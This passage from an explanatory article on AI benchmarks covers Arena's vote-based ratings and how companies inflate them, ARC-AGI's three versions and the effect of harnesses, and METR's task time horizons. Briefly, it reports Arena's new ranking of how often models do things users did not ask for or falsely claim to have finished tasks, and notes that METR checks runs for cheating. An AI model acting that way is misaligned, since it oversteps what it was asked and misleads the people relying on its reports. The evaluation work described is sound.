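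The share of votes a model wins is a poor basis for a ranking, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that is also common in sport. It gives each competitor *i* a positive strength *π*ᵢ and assumes that

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = *π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard shows them on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in strength. If *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the two ratings, the formula becomes

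*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between the two, since 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and 1/1.56 is about 0.64. If the second model leads a third by another 100 points, the first should beat the third 76% of the time, even if no visitor has ever compared them. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models without testing every pair, but this depends on preferences being consistent in this way.

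The ratings have no maximum because the votes aren't scored against an answer key, and a better model can always win more votes against the current leader. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would change nothing.

The models can still become hard to tell apart, because a visitor has to notice that one answer is better. Suppose that 80% of requests are so easy that two models answer them equally well, and visitors choose at random. A model that wins every vote on the other 20% then gets 60% of all votes (0.5 × 80% + 20%), which is a lead of about 70 rating points. Further improvement on the hard requests can't increase that lead.

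The current ratings are very close. In the ranking for 16–22 November in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 1527 points, and two other versions of Gemini 4 follow with 1520 and 1513. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is 22nd with 1488. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat Kimi K3 only 56% of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place are within two points of each other, so the expected win rate between any two of them is at most 50.3%. Establishing a difference that small would take more than 100,000 direct votes.

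### What the voters reward

Arena measures its visitors' preferences, which only partly reflect a model's ability. People may like an answer for its tone or layout, and they can't always tell whether a long calculation is right. White and colleagues found in 2024 that LiveBench and Arena scores mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.91. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Arena than on LiveBench, and the researchers suggested that people liked the models' style.

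In the November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 has 1503 points, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company. On LiveBench 2.0, Fable shares second place. The two results are compatible if Fable's advantage is in long, difficult tasks that few visitors try in a chat window.

The visitors are not typical users either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that many are software developers, and that a public sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The mix of requests also changes, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. An unchanged model that was good at Russian would have gained points over that period.

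People's expectations change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that Arena visitors' standards have risen, based on records of how they judged the same fixed versions of models over many months. If visitors become equally strict about both answers they compare, the ranking stays the same. But the ratings only compare models with one another, so they can't show how far models have come in absolute terms.

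Other researchers have applied the design to narrower kinds of work. *DSArena* (2026) lists earlier versions for code completion and scientific questions and adds one for data analysis, where people compare two finished reports. It records their reasons along with their votes, which may help separate the quality of the analysis from its presentation.

### Choosing the best of many scores

Rankings by vote have no answer key to memorise, but companies can still improve their ratings without improving their models much. Singh and colleagues examined records of 2 million votes on 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this, and say the study began when they noticed how seldom one of those models appeared.

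"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that Arena allowed some companies to test many unnamed versions of a model at once and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 such versions on the main site and 16 more on the image ranking in the weeks before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. Google tested ten between January and March. The researchers found none from universities.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because each score includes some luck. The team tested this by entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the gap. A company could exploit this chance variation, since with margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies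 would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

The study also simulated the advantage, but its figures don't agree. In one place it reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and in another about 50 points from testing twenty. The experiment on the real site is better evidence, although it involved only two pairs.

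Some of the gain is real. If one version really is more popular, choosing it is ordinary product development, and visitors get a model they like better. The part of the score due to luck would shrink if Arena discarded the votes from private testing and collected new ones after the release. But a company with 27 attempts still has a better chance of finding a popular version than a company with one. Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish the scores of all the versions tested and allow each company perhaps three at a time.

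### Llama 4 and the operators' reply

When Meta announced Llama 4, it reported an Arena rating of 1417 for its Maverick model, which put it in second place. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had adapted this version to human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the version's contests so people could see what voters had liked, and changed their rules to make results reproducible. When they tested the version that anyone could download, it came 32nd.

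The two versions had a common origin and probably similar knowledge, so the difference of about 30 places came largely from how they talked to people. This showed, more convincingly than any simulation, that a company can tune a model for Arena.

The operators disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion* when it appeared later that month. They said that it contained factual errors, that a company doesn't treat others unfairly by submitting more models, and that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public could not use. The last point is reasonable for a customer choosing a model, but the statistical objection remains, because readers can't judge the score a company kept without knowing how many versions it tried. Arena could publish that number without naming or ranking the rejected versions.

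### Unequal access to the votes

Arena also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%. Over the whole period, OpenAI received an estimated 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. The 83 models with openly published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) together received 29.7%.

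The more often a model appears on Arena, the more precise its rating becomes and the more data its developer can collect. A company that runs its model on its own computers sees every request that visitors send to the model, while developers whose models run elsewhere could ask Arena for only 20% of the data involving their models. These requests are useful because some recur. Of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

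To find out how much such data helps, the team trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only how much of their final training data came from Arena. It then compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena's visitors, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training data from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
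| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

By the Bradley-Terry formula, going from 23.5% to 49.9% against this opponent corresponds to a gain of about 200 points. The gain on the real site could be quite different, because this test used a language model as the judge and only one opponent.

The experiment establishes that access to Arena data is a large advantage on Arena's own ranking. Singh and colleagues also see the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the models adapted to Arena without getting better in general, but the experiment doesn't establish that. There is little reason to expect practice in conversation to raise scores on a multiple-choice exam, and the copies trained on Arena data may have become better at conversation with anyone. A comparison on requests from a different group of users would settle whether they did.

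Removing old models causes another problem. Arena officially listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing. The ratings of these models depend on the requests people made while they still appeared regularly. In a simulation with four models, the second model beat the fourth 90% of the time on one kind of task and only 20% of the time on another. Early votes were mostly on the first kind of task and later votes mostly on the other. When the fourth model was removed halfway through, the second kept its early wins and avoided the later defeats, which changed the final order of the models. So Arena, like LiveBench, has trouble comparing models from different years, even though it ranks them in one list.

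### A business that ranks its customers

Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. In October investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

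The money pays for a permanent staff with a reason to keep the test going, which LiveCodeBench and Dynabench lacked. But some of the companies Arena ranks are its customers, which gives it a reason to please them. This doesn't show that payment affects the ratings, but unless Arena publishes the records, outsiders can't check how it chooses which models appear or how many versions a customer has tested.

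Arena no longer relies on preference alone. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) describes a ranking of how well models behave, which Arena introduced with the October funding. Arena counts how often models do things the user did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or say they have finished a task when they haven't. OpenAI's models took several of the top places in the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Unlike a preference rating, a rate of false claims has a best possible value, zero, so this ranking could saturate as models approach it.

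## ARC-AGI: one test in three versions

LiveBench and Arena renew their questions but keep to a type of task that models can be trained on. The makers of ARC-AGI have twice replaced the test itself, each time looking for tasks that ordinary people can do and the best AI models can't.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the test in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a poor sign of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program trained on millions of games may beat a child who learned the rules last week, but the child learned far more from each game. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* accordingly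 defines AGI as a system that can learn as efficiently as humans.

To compare people and machines on these terms, Chollet needed puzzles that require very little prior knowledge. His puzzles rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or pick up very early, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a shape can have an inside and an outside. The puzzles contain no words and don't depend on a particular culture.

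A simple ARC puzzle might show three pairs of coloured grids. Each input grid has several green outlines on a black background, some closed and some with a gap. In the matching output grid, yellow fills the closed outlines and the others stay empty. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the output with every cell correct. Most people would see the rule within seconds. A language model usually receives the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each of ten colours. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answers to old ones should not help.

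### Version 1 and the arrival of o3

People found the first version easy. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried its private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle.

Programs improved slowly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third version, reports that 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of handwritten operations, and similar programs dominated for the next three years. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during a 2024 contest with over $1 million in prizes. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a model adjusts its weights to each puzzle before answering. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), cites the unclaimed grand prize as strong evidence that "the solution does not yet exist".

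On 20 December 2024, two weeks after that report, Chollet announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Models like o3 write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The Foundation believes this reasoning accounts for the high scores, because models without it still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026. OpenAI also reported o3's jump on FrontierMath on 20 December, so the Foundation goes too far when it describes ARC-AGI-1 as the only benchmark of the time that precisely identified the change these models brought.

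### Version 2: more steps in each puzzle

ARC-AGI-2, released on 24 March 2025, kept the grids and made the rules more complicated. A puzzle might have a small key in one corner that pairs the number of holes in a shape with a colour. The solver has to work out that it is a key, count the holes in every other shape and colour each shape to match. People take about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for a version 1 puzzle. The makers tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved within two attempts.

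When ARC-AGI-2 launched, models without a reasoning stage scored 0% and those with one scored in single digits, according to ARC Prize (2025). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper released that May, reported a score of 3% for o3. Scores then rose quickly. A table by the company IntuitionLabs lists GPT-5.1 at 17.6% and its successor, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 54.2% in December 2025. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November.

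ARC Prize plots scores against the cost of running each system, because a model that reaches a high score by trying thousands of answers has not learned efficiently. The 2025 contest winner solved 24% at $0.20 a puzzle. By the end of 2026, high scores no longer needed a frontier model. Contest entries have to run offline on modest hardware, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% and that the best reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% using a compressed open model on four graphics cards in twelve hours.

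### Version 3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and nothing changes until it acts. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to learn how they behave by trial and error. The makers wanted to test whether a player can explore, choose a goal and plan, as well as infer a rule.

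The Foundation tried 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, with ten people per game, and considered only games that at least two of the ten finished on their first encounter. The final test has 135 games. Only 25 are public, and these are deliberately easier and different in kind from the rest. The Foundation uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models. Because these models run on their developers' computers, there is a small risk of leaks. The contest uses the last 55, which are fully private. In version 2, public puzzles outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

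When the Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that some people can solve each one. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of finishing a game. The chance that at least two people in ten finish it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ − 10 × 0.3 × 0.7⁹, or about 85%. So a game that most people fail would usually meet that threshold, though six or more people solved many of the actual games.

The scoring rule rewards using few actions. On each level, the makers rank the people who completed it by number of actions and take the middle one (if the number is even, whichever of the middle two used more actions). If that person needed *h* actions and the AI needed *a*, the AI's score for the level is

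*S* = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The makers stop a run at five times the human number, where the score would be only 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. The score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

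Suppose the human figure is 20 actions on every level. An AI takes 20 actions on each of the first two levels, 40 on each of the next two, and never finishes the last. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 32%, although it completed four of the five levels.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Specialised programs had done better on an early preview with only three hidden games. One of them, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen, scored 12.58%.

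### One model, two scores

The Foundation first tested every model through the same minimal harness, which showed the model the current screen and its own earlier replies and gave it no tools. The Foundation wanted to avoid measuring the skill of whoever built the harness, and it had evidence that this could happen. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without help and 97.1% in a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% either way.

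OpenAI objected in July 2026, after its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead. Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and produced a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for everyone to keep the comparison fair.

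In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, as described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the shared setup, called the "Standard" harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. The table gives scores on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort.

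| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort. In the standard harness, it did worse at low effort than with none, possibly because a model with no hidden reasoning puts more of its thinking into the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

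The standard harness therefore tests both whether a model can learn a new game and whether it can write notes good enough to continue from after losing its earlier reasoning. The people in the trials could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people. Unlike a harness built for the games, it contains no hints about them, and any developer can use the same settings. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, though those conditions may suit some models better than others.

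GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard harness in November and 100% with the adapter. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher in the standard harness, at 79% according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and 81.2% according to Faisal. ARC Prize's results table lists it at 97.72%, presumably with an adapter, so which model comes first depends on the harness. Fable's lead in the standard harness is uncertain, because with 55 games the standard error of each score could be as much as six points.

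Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the figure comparable with 7.8% is 62.7%. ARC Prize now promises to label the two kinds of result, but its main results table still lists Sol's 7.78% and GPT-6's 99.95% in one column with no note that the harnesses differ.

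### What one version's scores predicted about the next

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 (standard / adapter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | about 20% | | |
| Late 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | | |
| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7–87.5% | | |
| May 2025 | o3 | | 3% | |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | | 54.2% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% / – |
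| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% / – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% / 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% / 100% |

A high score on one version has been a poor predictor of the score on the next. The o3 preview scored close to the human level on version 1, but the released o3 scored 3% on version 2. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3.

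Models ranked in roughly the same order on version 2 as on version 1. In ARC Prize's results for the second half of 2026, models that scored about 87–91% on the first version scored 42–67% on the second, and those that scored 98.5% on the first scored at least 89% on the second. The ranking was less consistent between versions 2 and 3. In July, Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 and Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, but Opus 5 scored 30.2% on version 3, about four times Sol's score. The harness may explain part of that reversal, since OpenAI's change of settings roughly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

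Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. About five years passed between the publication of version 1 and o3's result. Models took less than 15 months to reach 89% on version 2, and a little over five months to reach 99.9% on version 3 with the adapter. The expert exams from GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam did not become steadily shorter-lived in this way. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and scores on version 3 can still rise in the standard harness, but models now seem to reach high scores on each new version faster than its makers can prepare the next one.

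### Did each version find a real gap?

The Foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and people, and that new versions are necessary because the gap moves. The record supports this best for version 1. For five years, larger models trained on more text raised scores only a little, and then a new kind of model raised them much more. Version 2 mostly required more of the same ability, and newer reasoning models had it within a year or so.

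The gap between models and people at the launch of version 3 was real but smaller than it looked from the scores. Much of the apparent inability to explore came from the harness, which kept models from remembering. Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimates the average human tester scored. If that estimate is right, people would probably average less than 48% on the harder semi-private games, so GPT-6 Astra may have passed the typical tester even in the standard harness. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but it calculated this one from ARC Prize's records of play.

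The makers had also expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but they report that this was wrong. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human figure on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The makers now say that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

That result depends on measuring efficiency by the number of actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while human testers received around $13 per game they tried, before bonuses. Chollet's definition refers to experience and prior knowledge, not money, so counting actions is reasonable. Prior knowledge is harder to equalise, because a model was trained on far more text than any tester has read, and nobody can measure how much of that helps.

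### Moving targets and narrow puzzles

Critics complain that the makers move the target whenever a model reaches it. The makers' definition of AGI has been consistent, though, and still rests on the 2019 idea of efficient learning. The makers also say they made clear when they launched version 3 that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. When OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an "AGI era", ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call the model AGI. Critics can still object that if no score on any version would be enough, the series can only show that a system is *not* AGI.

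Another complaint is that coloured grids are a narrow sample of what people can learn. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls Astra's success impressive but expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. ARC Prize agrees that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the world. Other tests of Astra gave mixed results. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra came first in Epoch AI's combined index of more than 50 benchmarks, but that Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can apparently rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 without improving on another broad measure.

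Small specialised systems are stronger evidence of narrowness. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Both beat o3's 3%, though on different sets of puzzles, and nobody would call either more generally intelligent than o3. A high score is therefore informative only if the system was not built or trained for the test, which is why ARC Prize separates its contest entries from general-purpose models.

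That distinction is hard to maintain, because developers can train general-purpose models on the format too. A company can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The Foundation believes that frontier models have been trained this intensively on versions 1 and 2, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it quotes reasoning by Gemini 3 Deep Think that correctly matched digits to ARC's colours, though the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. The model's training data clearly included ARC material, but the example can't show how much this raised its score.

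Specialised harnesses raise the same doubt. According to The Decoder, an observer complained that a solver by the start-up Poetiq was specific to ARC-AGI, and the company replied that the larger system behind it was meant for general use. Only results on other kinds of task could show whether that system works more generally.

The unfamiliar private games in version 3 are a sensible response, because practice on the 25 public games should help less. But developers could still train models on thousands of invented games with similar controls. A good check would be to give the same models a few games in a completely different format, such as sound or text, and see whether they keep their ranking and their advantage over people.

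### A fourth version and the condition for AGI

According to Faisal, the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and to focus it on an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. ARC Prize wrote in its post on Astra that it was considering how to test AI for open-ended innovation and repeated self-improvement.

In the December 2024 post on o3, Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. ARC Prize has since added that a future AGI should be able to solve version 3 in the standard harness, which no model has yet done. Solving it is only a minimum requirement. Chollet also treats the scores as evidence about when AGI will arrive. After Astra's result, he said that progress had been twice as fast as he had predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast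 earlier.

An advantage of his condition is that no developer can train for a test that doesn't exist yet. But it depends on how hard people look, and the Foundation's designers might miss a remaining gap if they ran out of ideas. The Foundation could make the condition more exact by asking independent designers for a fixed number of new kinds of task each year, testing untrained people and current models on them, and publishing the share on which people still did better. If that share stayed near zero for several years, it would give some support to the claim that no gap was left.

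Invention will also be hard to fit into the series. Versions 1 to 3 used tasks that untrained people could solve in a few minutes, so the makers could compare AI scores with human scores. Few people can produce a new idea on demand in a 90-minute session. If version 4 compares AI with exceptional inventors instead, a low score will no longer mean that AI lacks something ordinary people have.

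## METR's time horizon: measuring by the length of tasks

ARC-AGI's third version compares AI with people by counting the actions each needs to finish a game. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers could lose control of AI agents, instead measures tasks by how long they take people. It introduced this approach in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the human working time of tasks that METR predicts the model will complete half the time.

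Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no maximum, because a task can always be longer. It also lets METR plot models from 2019 and 2026 on one chart. The first version showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. The chart became famous. Transformer's critical article *Against the METR graph* notes that the forecasters at the AI Futures Project called the chart the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI.

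### From working hours to a curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all of which a program can mark. They range from about a second to 30 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, usually gives them the same instructions as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours, because √(1 × 4) = 2.

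METR then gives the model a set of tools and runs it about six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, a computer fits a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks toward 0% on very long ones. For a task of length *t* and a model with horizon *h*,

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* × log₂(*t*/*h*))).

The slope *b* sets how steeply the model's chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. METR fits *h* and *b* to the model's recorded successes and failures.

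Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and the chance is about 20%. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which for this model would be about one hour.

A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about four hours. Agents usually finish several times faster. The model's predicted 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it solved a third every time, failed another third every time and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83%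 of cases, a model's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, with the predicted chances of success, this would have happened only about 60% of the time. Running a model more often on the same tasks therefore adds little information, so METR needs more tasks to make the horizon more precise.

### When the tasks are too short

Now suppose a new model has a horizon of 32 hours and the same slope, but the longest tasks in the suite take 16 hours. The model will succeed on about 67% of the 16-hour tasks. Its success rate never falls to 50% within the suite, so METR has to extend the curve past the data to find the horizon.

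The estimated horizon then depends heavily on the slope. If the model solves 67% of the 16-hour tasks, the horizon is 54 hours with a slope of 0.4, 32 hours with a slope of 0.7, and 26 hours with a slope of 1. A time horizon can therefore saturate even though its scale has no maximum. Saturation shows up as a very wide margin of error instead of a cluster of scores near 100%.

METR ran into this problem within a year. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. At the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but the upper end of its 95% range was about 21 hours.

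### A second version of the suite

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the definition or human completion time of 53 others. This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports that the upper end of Opus 4.5's range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

METR also re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, which linked the two versions. The table shows some of the results.

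| Model | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made progress look faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131, which raises the implied growth in horizons from about 4.6-fold a year to about 6.9-fold. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it accepted a small change in what it was measuring in return for a better task suite.

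The new doubling time is within the old margin of error of 129 to 211 days. But as METR points out, that margin allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks had stayed in the suite. The choice of tasks can evidently change the trend as well as individual horizons.

METR moved to different testing software at the same time. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes, but all the differences were within the margins of error. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to their harness, so METR combined their old figures with the new ones for later models. The resulting trend since 2019 still had a doubling time of 196 days.

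### Many horizons for one model

Claude Opus 4.6 came out a few days after the new suite and nearly saturated it. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then lowered the estimate to 12 in March. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers about 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. Cotra, who works at METR, calls the benchmark nearly saturated and does not take the 12 hours literally.

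METR lowered the estimate because it found a mistake in its analysis. The fitting program penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model succeeds on most of the suite, and a flatter curve through its results falls to 50% at a longer task length. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

In a research note after the correction, METR tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same results. The table shows how some of them changed Opus 4.6's horizon.

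| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| As first published | about 14.5 hours |
| Mistake corrected | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | about 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure reveals a flaw in the method, which can give a model a shorter horizon for better results. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless mistakes on them flatten the fitted curve. When METR recalculated the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had made no such mistakes, the curve became steeper and the horizon fell by three hours.

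The private-task figure depends on very few tasks. Only 34 of the 228 are public, and five of those come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the result mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change a horizon estimate.

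The adjustment for task lengths is the least certain. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR could not rule out that a proper correction would leave frontier models' horizons unchanged, or that it would lower them by 60%.

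### Past 16 hours

In April 2026 Lee warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR (2026) could not use the tasks to set an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Because the tests alone could no longer support that judgement, METR based it partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic.

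METR published a new version of the chart on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces an index called MCI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added more open-ended tasks and others that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

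These figures roughly fit the earlier ones. The time horizon rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February to about 40 hours in September, which is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one about every four months. Progress was faster than Cotra had expected in January, when Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

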